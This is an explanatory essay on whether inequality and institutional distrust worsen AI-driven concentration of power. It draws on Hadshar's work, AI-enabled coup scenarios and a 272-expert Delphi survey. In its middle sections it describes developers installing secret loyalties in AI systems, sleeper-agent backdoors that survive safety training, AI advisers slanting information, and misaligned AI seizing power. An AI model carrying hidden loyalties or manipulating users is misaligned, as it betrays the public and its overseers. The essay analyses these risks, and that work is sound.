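# Whether social inequality and low trust in institutions make AI-driven concentration of power harder to prevent

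## What is claimed about inequality, distrust and AI-driven concentration of power?

AI-driven concentration of power happens when artificial intelligence (AI) helps a small group come to make the important decisions for everyone else without effective checks. The group might be the heads of an AI company, a president with a few loyal officials, or a mix of the two. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how much it depends on the kind of society in which AI arrives.

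The conditions argument is that inequality and distrust make AI-driven concentration of power harder to prevent. On this view, if two countries adopted the same AI system at the same time, power would be easier to seize or hoard in the one where a few families own much of the wealth and most people think officials are corrupt than in the one where incomes are fairly even and most people expect the courts, the tax office and the newspapers to do their jobs. The direct-risk argument is that concentrated power is itself a main risk from AI, because AI can create it even in a fairly equal and trusting society.

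### Power and the checks on it

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. Their definition of the extreme case requires that AI enable an actor to gain power, that the actor use that power to disempower most people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Social conditions probably matter more for the later steps than for the gaining of power. Chips, talent and luck in research largely determine whether one laboratory pulls far ahead of its rivals, but whether its owners can turn that lead into command over a government depends on who is able to stop them.

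Courts, legislatures, elections, the press, rival organisations, strikes and refusals to obey all act as checks on power. Some checks are not written into any constitution. The economist Lionel Page, in *AI and democracy* (2026), gives the example of the cost of spying on people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. An AI agent assigned to each citizen could do that work for a fraction of the cost.

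AI could also strengthen checks on power. Page cites Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists built to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. He also cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. His hopeful case depends on competition and transparency keeping AI companies from slanting what their systems tell people. Whether much the same technology helps citizens or is used to monitor them could therefore differ between countries.

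Concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, requires any account of such a disaster to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The conditions argument attributes that failure to checks that were already weak when AI arrived, while the direct-risk argument holds that AI could defeat even checks that were working well.

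### Measuring inequality

Income is what a household receives over a year, and wealth is what it owns minus what it owes. Wealth probably matters more for power, since wealthy people can vote shares, fund a campaign or buy a newspaper. But most comparisons between countries use income because the data are better.

The usual measure of income inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 1 (one person has all the income). Many publications use a scale of 0 to 100 instead. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains the coefficient as the average income gap between two people who meet at random, divided by twice the mean income.

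Suppose five households earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, so their mean income is 40. Drawing two households at random, with replacement, gives 25 possible ordered pairs. The income gaps across these pairs add up to 800, so the average gap is 32. Dividing 32 by twice the mean, or 80, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.40.

A graph leads to the same number. Line the households up from poorest to richest and add up their shares of the total as you go: 5%, 15%, 30%, 50%, 100%. The line through these points is the Lorenz curve. If all incomes were equal it would be a straight diagonal with an area of 0.50 beneath it. Here the area beneath the curve is 0.30, which leaves 0.20 between the curve and the diagonal, and 0.20 divided by 0.50 is again 0.40. (The textbook formula in CORE Econ's *Measuring economic inequality* leaves out the draws in which a household meets itself. It would give 0.50 for these five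 households, though in a country of millions the difference vanishes.)

Taxes and benefits change a country's Gini coefficient considerably. CORE Econ puts the Netherlands' Gini in 2020 at 0.40 for market income, which is income before taxes and benefits, and 0.31 for disposable income, which is what households could spend. Anyone comparing countries has to check which measure a study uses. The data source also matters, because the World Bank figures behind Our World in Data's *Gini coefficient* pool two kinds of national survey.

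A more serious weakness of the Gini for studying concentrated power is that it barely reflects changes at the very top. If one person in a country with a Gini of 0.40 came to receive 1% of the national income, and everyone else gave up the same small proportion of theirs, the coefficient would rise only to about 0.406. A study that finds no link between the Gini and the loss of checks on power may therefore have missed the fortunes that people worry about.

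### Measuring trust

Institutional trust is people's confidence that bodies such as governments, courts, the press and companies will act competently and fairly. It is different from trust in strangers. Someone who trusts strangers enough to leave her bicycle unlocked may still think parliament is corrupt.

The broadest recent figures come from *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Across the members surveyed, 40% of people have high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% have little or none. Significantly more people trust the police, the courts, local government and the civil service. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service asked Americans the same question. Its *How trust in the U.S. government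 compares with democracies* reports that 27% trusted the federal government, which would place the United States 31st of 39 countries.

Such a number does not directly measure how well a country could resist a seizure of power. People who report low trust in the national government may simply dislike the party in office, and may still trust the courts that would have to rule against that party if it tried to seize power. Surveys of trust also don't measure whether an institution deserves it.

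### What each argument claims

The conditions argument bundles several claims together, and a person could accept one of them while rejecting the rest.

One claim is that inequality weakens checks on power. Timcke (2025) argues in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* that the rich outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and the media, and that this undermines democracy whatever they intend. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, add that inequality also does harm through corruption, populism and public discontent.

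Another claim is that distrust weakens checks on power. Exposing a bribe does little if readers assume the newspaper is lying, and a court order does little if officials expect the public not to care when they ignore it. Inequality and distrust may also feed each other. King's College London's *Wealth inequality risks triggering societal collapse within next decade, report finds* describes a roundtable whose participants saw a loop in which a state that fails to tax wealth cannot pay for good public services, trust in politics falls, and politicians then avoid honest discussion of the cause. This is expert opinion, which is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

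The remaining claim is that inequality and distrust let economic pressure override safety. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, may lose customers to its rivals if it delays a release for further tests, so somebody outside the company has to be able to insist on the delay. According to the claim, an unequal and distrustful country lacks such a check because the government depends too heavily on the company's money and the public has no regulator it trusts. But the pressure does not depend on inequality. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect decision-makers everywhere to face pressure to replace people with AI, and expect those who resist to lose out to those who do not. To support the claim, one has to show that inequality or distrust adds to the pressure or makes it harder for outsiders to insist on a delay.

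Comparing the two imaginary countries cannot separate these claims, because the countries differ in both inequality and trust. It would help to also consider an equal country whose people distrust their institutions and an unequal one whose people trust them.

The direct-risk argument is that AI could remove a check on power. Rulers and company heads have always needed the cooperation of large numbers of people, who could refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of soldiers who refuse orders and officials who stall. If loyal AI systems do the work instead, this check disappears, and workers lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. *Extreme power concentration* from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. The point about soldiers and officials does not depend on how economically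 unequal a country is.

The economic half of the argument is less independent of inequality than it looks. The LessWrong post reasons that automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, and that this concentrates power because far fewer people own much capital than have labour to sell. In a country where every household held an equal stake in the machines, the same shift would concentrate much less. (It might still concentrate control, since managers can run a company that millions of people own.)

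The conditions argument compares societies, while the direct-risk argument is about how large the danger is. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of a small group taking lasting control is 10% in the equal, trusting country and 20% in the unequal, distrustful one. Then both arguments are right. If the chances are one in a million and two in a million, only the conditions argument is right, because the unequal country is worse placed to prevent a takeover but a takeover is very unlikely in either country. If the chance is 30% in both, only the direct-risk argument is right, and making a country more equal would not reduce this particular danger.

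### How inequality and concentrated power might be connected

Inequality could cause concentrated power, amplify it, result from it, or be irrelevant to it. Timcke treats it as a cause, because wealthy people already buy influence and can also own AI.

One claim is that inequality acts as an amplifier, doing limited harm until a technology multiplies what money can do. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, supposes that AI's destructive effects would probably have stayed limited in the far more equal America of the 1950s and 1960s. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) offers a mechanism. Until now it has been unclear whether large pools of capital earn better returns than small ones. AI makes it easier to extract value from information and makes capital more important, so investors may do best by pooling their money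 and letting very few people or AI agents make the decisions. Nobody has yet shown this prediction to be correct.

*Gradual Disempowerment* presents inequality as a result of AI replacing workers. Companies that replace workers grow richer and use the money to shape policy and opinion in favour of more replacement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, also treats inequality as a result, since its definitions describe the centralisation of power as leading to greater inequality. Experts who rank that risk highly have therefore not expressed a view on whether existing inequality contributes to it.

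Finally, domestic inequality has no obvious part in some of the routes that Stead and Hobbs list. For example, an even distribution of income would not stop a laboratory's AI from improving itself so quickly that no rival could catch up, or an attacker from hacking into AI systems and taking control of them.

| If inequality is... | ...one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| a cause | Checks fail more often in unequal countries, mainly to people who were rich before AI arrived, and recover where inequality falls |
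| an amplifier | Equally capable AI shifts more power in unequal countries than in equal ones |
| a result | Inequality rises after a few actors gain control of AI, including in countries that started out equal |
| irrelevant | Equal and unequal countries lose their checks at the same rate when the leading actor has the same advantage in AI |

More than one row can be true at once. *AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which inequality undermines democracy and weakened democracies adopt policies that raise inequality further. If that is right, inequality that rises after power has concentrated may also have contributed to the concentration. Distrust could play any of the same roles. It would be a symptom, for example, if people lost faith in institutions because a small group had captured them.

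### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can fill in that table yet, because nobody has observed extreme AI-driven concentration of power. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that it would go far beyond anything in the past. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence: how often unequal democracies lose their checks on power, who gets their way when companies lobby, what people tell pollsters, and how AI companies behave when safety costs them money. This evidence is informative only if the future resembles the past in the relevant way, and part of the direct-risk argument is that it won't. For example, if past coups failed because soldiers refused to fire, they are a poor guide to a world of automated armies.

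Correlations involving these stand-ins also don't establish what causes what. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), people who feel that they have a say in what the government does are much more likely to trust it. Having a say may produce trust, trusting people may be more likely to believe that someone is listening, or education may produce both trust and the feeling of having a say.

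Unequal countries may have weaker democracies because inequality damages democracy, or because a weak democracy lets the rich keep taxes low. The second possibility is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produced the supposed cause. Knowing which came first helps tell the two apart, though a loop like the one Bell and Korinek describe has no clear beginning.

Countries also differ in lasting ways that are hard to measure, such as their colonial history or the age of their courts. Over twenty years, for example, one country's Gini might rise from 0.27 to 0.32 while the strength of its checks stays at 90 out of 100, and another's might rise from 0.45 to 0.50 while its checks stay at 60. Inequality seems to go with weak checks when all four readings are pooled, but neither country's checks weakened as its inequality rose. Researchers compare each country only with its own past by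 including country fixed effects, which give every country its own baseline. They can then test whether a country's checks weaken when its own inequality rises.

Country fixed effects remove only the differences between countries that stay constant over time. Researchers could still be misled by reverse causation, or by a banking crisis that both makes a country more unequal and brings an aspiring strongman to office. The method also discards the variation between countries, which is most of the variation in inequality because inequality usually changes slowly. If inequality causes harm over generations, a study with country fixed effects could easily fail to detect it.

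## Why do some researchers count concentrated power among the main risks from AI?

According to the direct-risk argument, AI could let powerful people act without the cooperation of the many others they now depend on. In her profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon.

The worry is older than today's AI systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) described AI helping a small group gain power over everyone else as a more likely threat than a war between AI and humanity. It discussed the temptation of such power more than how anyone would get it. Hadshar tries to explain the steps involved.

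### Workers who cannot refuse

The printing press helped move power from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to industrialists. But each invention replaced only some kinds of work, so most people could still sell their labour. AI might replace most kinds at once. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating all occupations, the date moved to 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap is a good reason not to rely on either date. But the argument requires only that AI take over the jobs in which a refusal matters most, such as those of soldiers, police officers and senior officials.

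In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar also explains why money might buy more power than it does today. A billionaire who wants more work done now has to find willing people with the right skills. Organisations tend to stop getting more efficient beyond a certain size, and the human population grows slowly. But the owner of an AI system can keep making copies of it as long as he can pay for the chips to run them. He would be able to turn wealth into labour, and that labour into more wealth, much faster than anyone can now.

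These effects would concentrate power only if some people had more access to AI than others. Hadshar expects this to happen, partly because rich people can buy more computing power and partly because a few developers may keep the best systems to themselves. The first company to automate its own AI research might also set off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then grow until no rival could catch up.

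Hadshar's argument is a forecast about future AI systems. She says that if AI never improved beyond its level at the time of the interview, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power, though she would still expect some companies to have a lot of influence. Anyone who doubts that AI will come to do most human work therefore has little reason to accept the rest of her argument.

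### From AI workers to political control

Someone with a large AI workforce would still need a way to gain control of a government. Hadshar expects that to happen through some mixture of power grabs, economic forces and interference with people's ability to understand what is going on.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed treatment of power grabs. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile based largely on that paper, distinguishes seizures of power by AI developers, by military leaders and by politicians in office. A general, for example, could give unlawful orders to AI-controlled weapons that cannot refuse them. An elected president could use AI to watch and arrest the opposition.

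Less obviously, a developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave as buyers expect while serving one person or a small group. A system could also pass this loyalty on when it helps train its successor, and a government might eventually buy secretly loyal systems for its army and ministries. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have shown that something similar is possible on a small scale. They trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they meet a hidden trigger, and found that the hidden behavior could survive standard safety training. Hadshar notes that the hidden objectives in existing demonstrations are basic and easy to detect. She is less confident that future ones will be detected, because auditors may not get enough access or may have much weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

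Even without AI, a coup can take few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist on whom Hadshar draws, explains such cases by treating a coup as a coordination game. Other soldiers may stay in their barracks because they fear bloodshed, don't know what is happening or believe that everyone else supports the plotters. So soldiers' refusal to take part was already a weak check in some countries. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, which suggests that AI would make the biggest difference in the countries where people can now rely on soldiers to refuse.

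A company could also gain this kind of power without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, describes how a government could come to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic operations and find it harder each year to say no to the company. The company might have intelligence analysis and cyberweapons as good as a state's, without the legislature and courts that are supposed to control a state.

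AI could concentrate power through the economy. Governments currently have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because such citizens work more productively and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear, even if elections continued. An AI developer could also become extraordinarily rich. Workers receive roughly half of world output, or about $50 trillion a year, and a company with a monopoly on AI that replaced them might collect a large part of that sum. Walmart, the company with the highest revenue, takes in about $0.68 trillion a year.

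In the extreme case, one country or company would outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country starts with half of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's would grow by a factor of about 1.26 each year and reach 99 to 1 after about 20 years. But no country today produces close to half of world output, and the country would have to keep its technology from spreading for those two decades, which would mean giving up gains from trade. Hadshar calls the economic routes quite speculative, and that seems right for this one in particular.

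Most people would lose out if a small group took over, so they would probably resist if they noticed it happening. But companies and governments may hide what their systems can do, and events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may also come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them.

The profile illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which holds three of the nine seats on a council that controls all American AI development and supplies the software the council relies on. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict disaster. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, which tell them the merger is in the national interest, and the attempt to block it fails. The story gives no evidence that AI advisers could be this persuasive.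 Hadshar describes interference with knowledge as the least studied of the routes, and thinks it would probably not be enough on its own.

Each route makes the others easier to follow. A company that controls information can more easily avoid taxes and regulation, and it can spend the money it saves on more influence over politicians. This is why Hadshar worries more about combinations of these routes than about a single coup.

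### Why it might last

Dictatorships have ended because people went on strike or rebelled, the dictator died, or a foreign power intervened. Hadshar thinks AI could weaken all of these limits. Strikes and uprisings would lose most of their force. AI systems could go on applying a dead ruler's values. If one country dominated the world, no foreign power would be left to challenge it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime can never be certain its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could build AI supporters that would, and keep backup copies of them. It also suggests that advanced AI might let people make commitments that bind them indefinitely. Hadshar sees a danger in such commitments too, because a state could use threats to force other states to recognise its regime forever.

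The argument that AI could make a regime permanent assumes that the regime can control its AI systems' goals over very long periods. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, for systems powerful enough to keep a regime in place. A ruler who relied on badly aligned AI might lose power to it. Solving alignment would remove that obstacle, because obedient AI would serve a dictator as reliably as it would serve anyone else. Making AI do what its operators want therefore doesn't prevent concentrated power, and could make it last longer.

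### Which steps depend on the society

Inequality and distrust matter for some of these steps and hardly at all for others.

| Step | Does it need prior inequality? | Does it need prior distrust? |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces soldiers, officials and other workers | No | No |
| One developer gains a large lead | No, though someone must pay for the computing power | No |
| A developer installs secret loyalties or hacks military systems | No | No |
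| Income moves from workers to owners of capital, and brings them power | Largely, because the effect depends on how few people own capital | No |
| Rich people get much better access to AI | Yes | No |
| An elected leader makes government AI loyal to himself | No, but inequality might help him win support | No, but distrust of courts might help him ignore them |
| The public fails to notice or to organise | No, but rich people can pay for more persuasion | No, but distrust may make it harder to agree on what is true |

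A country could have low income inequality, honest courts and a population that trusts its institutions. Its army could still buy AI systems that are secretly loyal to the head of the only company that makes good ones. Low inequality would not reveal that loyalty, and the courts could not enforce a ruling against an army that had stopped obeying them. High trust might even make things worse if it meant that nobody insisted on inspecting the systems.

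How much social conditions matter probably depends on how far the best AI is ahead of the others. If it is only slightly better, a would-be ruler still needs money, allies and a public that doesn't resist, and inequality and distrust could make all three easier to get. If the lead is overwhelming, a would-be ruler can do without them. The direct-risk argument is strongest in the second case, which is also furthest from anything that has happened. Even then, social conditions might have affected earlier whether one company could build up such a lead.

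### What 272 experts believed

The largest recent survey of opinion on this is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The researchers published the results in June 2026.

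The study covered 24 risks. Experts estimated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who put 5, 13, 30, 34 and 18 points on the five levels would give the risk an average severity of 3.47. Experts did this once assuming that companies and governments continue as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

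Power centralisation scored 3.47 in the scenario where nothing changes, just below the highest score of 3.49. The experts gave it an average 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), which fell to 11% with pragmatic mitigations. When asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%. Random choices from the 24 risks would have given each about 12.5%.

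Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe (interval 12.0% to 21.6%). This interval overlaps so much with the one for power centralisation that we cannot tell which of the two the experts considered more likely to end in catastrophe. The difference is larger with mitigations, at 7% for competitive dynamics and 11% for power centralisation. One participant said power centralisation persists because the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits. Inequality and unemployment did not make the top five for severity, but its chance of catastrophe with mitigations was also 11%.

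The scores do not show whether the experts accept the direct-risk argument. The category was called "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition covered the concentration of resources as well as power. An expert worried about a military coup and one worried about a few companies taking most of the profits from AI could both have given it a high score, and there is no way to tell their answers apart.

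The threshold for catastrophe makes this worse. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion of financial loss, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as "authoritarian lock-in". But $100 billion is less than 0.1% of annual world output. A monopoly could cause a loss that large in a country that remained a healthy democracy, so the 18.0% is not the chance of extreme concentration of power.

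The percentages are also beliefs, as the researchers stress. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average belief, and a panel can agree closely and still be wrong. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most accurate forecasters do. There is also no record of similar events against which to check estimates for power centralisation. The survey does show that the concern is common among people who study AI risks, well beyond the few dozen whom 80,000 Hours knew to be working on the problem.

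### Could power stay distributed?

One objection is that the chain of events might stop at an early step. AI could turn out to be less useful for research or persuasion than Hadshar fears, or an intelligence explosion might stall and let rivals catch up. The most capable models might also become cheap enough for many companies to build. Hadshar accepts that all of these are possible. She adds that people who don't trust their AI systems will use them less, and that someone plotting a coup may decide against it if he fears his AI might turn on him.

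Most politicians, generals and billionaires also have a lot to lose, because they would end up outside the small group that took over. This gives them good reason to stop a takeover, and they have lawyers, newspapers and votes to do it with. Hadshar counts this among the reasons for hope, but says they can only act if they understand what is happening in time.

That reply convinces some people that lasting autocracy is more likely than not. They argue that people will need a year or two to see that layoffs are part of a general crisis, and legislators will need two or three more to pass a law. By then AI companies will be rich enough to weaken it. If lobbying removes 80% of a law's effect, a law that would have cut the companies' power by 60% cuts it by only 12%. In earlier struggles, such as the one against Standard Oil, the public could still strike or boycott while it organised, but the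 layoffs that alert people to the AI crisis would also take away their ability to strike.

That last point explains why past successes might not repeat themselves, but we can't tell who wins from the delays alone. Suppose the leading companies start with 2% of the power that matters, however one measures it, and a law takes four years. If their share doubles every year, they have 32% when the law arrives. If it doubles every two years, they have 8%, and the law may well be in time. Nobody has measured this growth rate. Researchers have measured how quickly AI systems improve at various tasks, but a company doesn't necessarily become twice as powerful when its models become twice as good.

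The reasoning also treats AI companies as a single bloc, although they compete with one another and some would welcome rules that hurt a rival. It assumes that lobbying becomes more effective as the companies grow, but their growth could just as easily provoke a backlash that helps their opponents win elections. Regulators and courts can also use existing laws without waiting for new ones. A model that leaves these things out will predict that society responds too late because its assumptions lead to that result. The argument suggests that a slow response is dangerous, but it does not justify a probability above 50%.

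### Would a single developer be safer?

A different objection is that concentration might be worth accepting for its benefits. Competition gives AI developers a reason to skimp on safety, and a developer with no rivals could test for as long as it liked. If only one actor had dangerous AI, fewer people could use it to make biological weapons. And a world under one government would have no wars between great powers.

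Hadshar takes this seriously and thinks it unclear whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks overall. She replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical safeguards could reduce those risks without a monopoly. Some measures also help with both problems. An audit for hidden objectives, for example, could find a secret loyalty someone had installed or a dangerous goal the AI had picked up by accident.

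Her most important reply is that the benefits come only after one actor has won, and until then the prospect of permanent defeat gives every rival a stronger reason to hurry, take risks and sabotage the others. People who hope for a safe monopoly have to explain how the world would get to one without the race they want to avoid.

An attempted coup could also increase the danger from AI itself. A small group that used AI systems to seize a country would have to trust those systems with weapons and administration, and could not easily ask other people to monitor them. Badly aligned AI would then have a much better chance of taking power than in a country where thousands of officials could still switch it off. The objection is strongest for a monopoly that a legitimate government openly creates and supervises, but even then it depends on citizens keeping control of the government.

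### Does concentrated power amount to a catastrophe?

It is possible to accept everything so far and still doubt that the result would be catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts the loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and leaves people no realistic way of getting their influence back. Handing decisions to AI is not enough, since people may keep the right to overrule it or replace it. (It is also uncertain whether rule by a few people would meet the definition, because those few would still be human.)

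A permanent loss is considerably less likely than a coup, because several things would have to happen first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a small group uses AI to seize one powerful government, a 30% chance that it goes on to control the important decisions everywhere, and a 50% chance that its control then becomes permanent. The chance of all three is 3%. Someone can therefore think an AI-enabled coup fairly likely and a permanent world dictatorship unlikely. Hadshar also treats the seizure of a single government as only a step, because no institution today makes all the important decisions.

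Hadshar is not very persuaded by the arguments that life under such a regime might be tolerable. Those arguments are that AI could create so much wealth that the rulers could make everyone rich at little cost to themselves, that rulers certain of staying in power would have less reason to censor or torture people, and that they might turn out to be decent. She argues that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that rulers whose position is secure have no reason to keep a promise once it becomes inconvenient. Even a kind ruler could make his own moral mistakes permanent, as the Romans might have done with theirs.

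How bad people expect concentrated power to be depends a good deal on how long they expect it to last, and the idea that it would be permanent is the most speculative part of the argument. But even a short-lived regime can do terrible harm. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years and killed about a quarter of the population.

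## How could inequality make concentration of power harder to prevent?

A would-be ruler who still needs other people has to pay them, persuade them or keep them from organising against him. Inequality could make all three easier. It could also give rich people a stronger motive to weaken democracy and angry voters a reason to let someone do it.

### Means, motive and anger

Rich people have more means to influence politics. In *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, Ansell and Samuels (2018) doubt that inequality does the damage most people expect, but they describe how it might. Elections are expensive, so candidates need wealthy donors. After an election, the wealthy can influence which proposals get considered. They can also promote the idea that they have earned their position, so that fewer people try to change anything.

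American finance companies spent about $2 billion on lobbying and federal campaigns in the 2015–16 election cycle. One person can now spend a good fraction of that. Elon Musk contributed almost $300 million to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, according to a Kirkus review of *The Nerd Reich*, a book about the politics of Silicon Valley. Someone worth $100 billion could give that much with about 0.3% of his wealth. The same share of a $200,000 household's wealth is $600, so it would take half a million such households to match the billionaire's contribution.

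Those households would also have to find one another and agree on what to support, while he can decide alone. Timcke thinks collective action is the only effective protection against being outbid in this way. But Ansell and Samuels cite several studies which find that inequality makes poorer people less interested in politics and less confident that they can affect it. If that is right, poorer people, whose main advantage is their number, are also the least likely to take part.

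Rich people in unequal countries may also have more to lose from democracy. The Irish Examiner's *Book review* describes a billionaire who backed a campaign against a proposed Californian law that would make residents worth more than $1 billion pay a one-off tax of 5% of their assets. Someone with $10 billion would owe $500 million, so they could spend $100 million on defeating the law and still save $400 million if they succeeded. Campaigning against a tax is ordinary politics, and the motive behind it threatens the checks on power only if it leads people to bribe judges or rig elections.

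In the fourth mechanism, which doesn't require the rich to do anything, people who feel cheated may vote for a leader who promises to punish the institutions that let them down. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, describes how elected leaders erode democracy by harassing the press, making courts less independent and defying the legislature. A voter who believes the courts protected the people who ruined his town has little reason to object when a leader weakens them.

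This mechanism is plausible, but its effects are hard to attribute to inequality. People in a town that loses its factory may turn against the courts because they became poorer, whatever happened to incomes at the top. Democracy can also decline without any rise in inequality, as Ansell and Samuels think it did in Turkey.

### Fortunes in the United States

Krugman argued in July 2026 that existing inequality will magnify the harm AI does. He compares today's America with that of the 1950s and 1960s, when the rich paid much higher tax rates and the government enforced antitrust law vigorously. He thinks wealth at the top is now far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He sees this concentration as both a cause and an effect of low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement.

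The comparison doesn't show whether inequality or policy makes the difference. An unequal country that strictly enforced antitrust law might contain an AI monopoly better than an equal country that didn't. Mid-century America is also an awkward model, because many Black citizens could not vote in practice. Ansell and Samuels describe it as a period when inequality was lower but democracy was arguably worse. Krugman allows that AI might provoke a backlash against the very rich, which could make the harm smaller than he expects.

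In *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz (2024) explains in more detail where the fortunes come from. He argues that many companies can survive competition over prices, though with lower profits, while competition over technology leaves one or a few winners. The winner protects its position with patents and regular updates, and buys companies that might become rivals. It can then charge well above its costs, and most of the extra profit goes to the founder and a few early investors. Kurz estimates that such monopoly profits now make up about 25% of American corporate income, compared with 31% in the Gilded Age.

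The winners use some of this money for lobbying and campaign donations. Some also control what other people read, since one billionaire controls X and another controls Meta. Meanwhile, workers without a college degree lose their livelihoods to automation and foreign competition, and Kurz thinks many of them turn to anti-democratic movements because nobody compensated them for the loss.

Kurz develops the argument in his 2026 book, *Private Power and Democracy's Decline*. In *Are Capitalism and Democracy Fundamentally Incompatible?*, Zakarin introduces an interview with Kurz by comparing today's centres of private power to the monarchies of the Enlightenment. In an endorsement on the book's Penguin Random House page, the political scientist Larry Diamond writes that AI and other information technology have greatly strengthened capitalism's tendency towards monopoly. His endorsement is not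 evidence for the claim, but it shows that the worry extends beyond economists.

If Kurz is right, a founder's fortune and political power both come from control of a technology. Taxing the founder's wealth would reduce what he could spend on politics, but his company might remain the only supplier of an AI system that the government cannot do without. Breaking up the company would address both problems. Unequal countries could therefore be more vulnerable to concentrated power even if making incomes more equal did little to protect them.

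His history also includes a case where extreme economic concentration did not prevent reform, although reform took decades. Between 1895 and 1904, more than 2,000 American companies merged into 157, leaving almost every industry controlled by a monopoly. Theodore Roosevelt and later Franklin Roosevelt restrained the monopolies.

### Equal rights and unequal power

Reformers like the Roosevelts relied on laws and elections. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that neither can hold private power over AI to account. In a democracy everyone has one vote and the same rights in court, but this formal equality has always existed alongside large differences in wealth. When a court protects everyone's property equally, the owner of a data centre gets far more protection than the owner of a laptop.

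Veitch argues that elections don't fix this because democratic constitutions leave most economic decisions to owners. Large companies can also move between countries, while enforcement agencies are small and can act only in their own country. Governments may not want to scrutinize these companies, since they buy surveillance and security systems from them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI for military, defence or national security purposes.

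Veitch also thinks autonomous AI agents will escape the law altogether. Laws work largely by threatening people with punishment, but an AI agent doesn't fear prison and can copy itself elsewhere. He calls this "a-legality", because the categories of legal and illegal no longer apply to what the agent does.

His point about formal equality supports the conditions argument. If equal rights do not offset unequal wealth, a country has to reduce differences in wealth or limit what wealth can buy. But he also claims that real legal control of AI would mean giving up property rights and other foundations of the capitalist economy. That seems too pessimistic, because American governments broke up monopolies and raised taxes on the rich without abolishing private property.

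The point about AI agents has little to do with inequality. Veitch expects dictatorships to lose control of such agents too, even though dictators don't have to respect anyone's property or worry about elections. A court can also fine the company that runs an AI agent, so it doesn't need to frighten the agent itself. Fines fail only if the company is already strong enough to ignore the court, which is the outcome the law was supposed to prevent.

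### When does subverting democracy pay?

Most rich people who dislike a tax hire lobbyists and don't try to change the system of government. Political economists have tried to work out when the rich would try to overthrow democracy, usually by comparing what the rich lose under democracy with what they would lose by getting rid of it.

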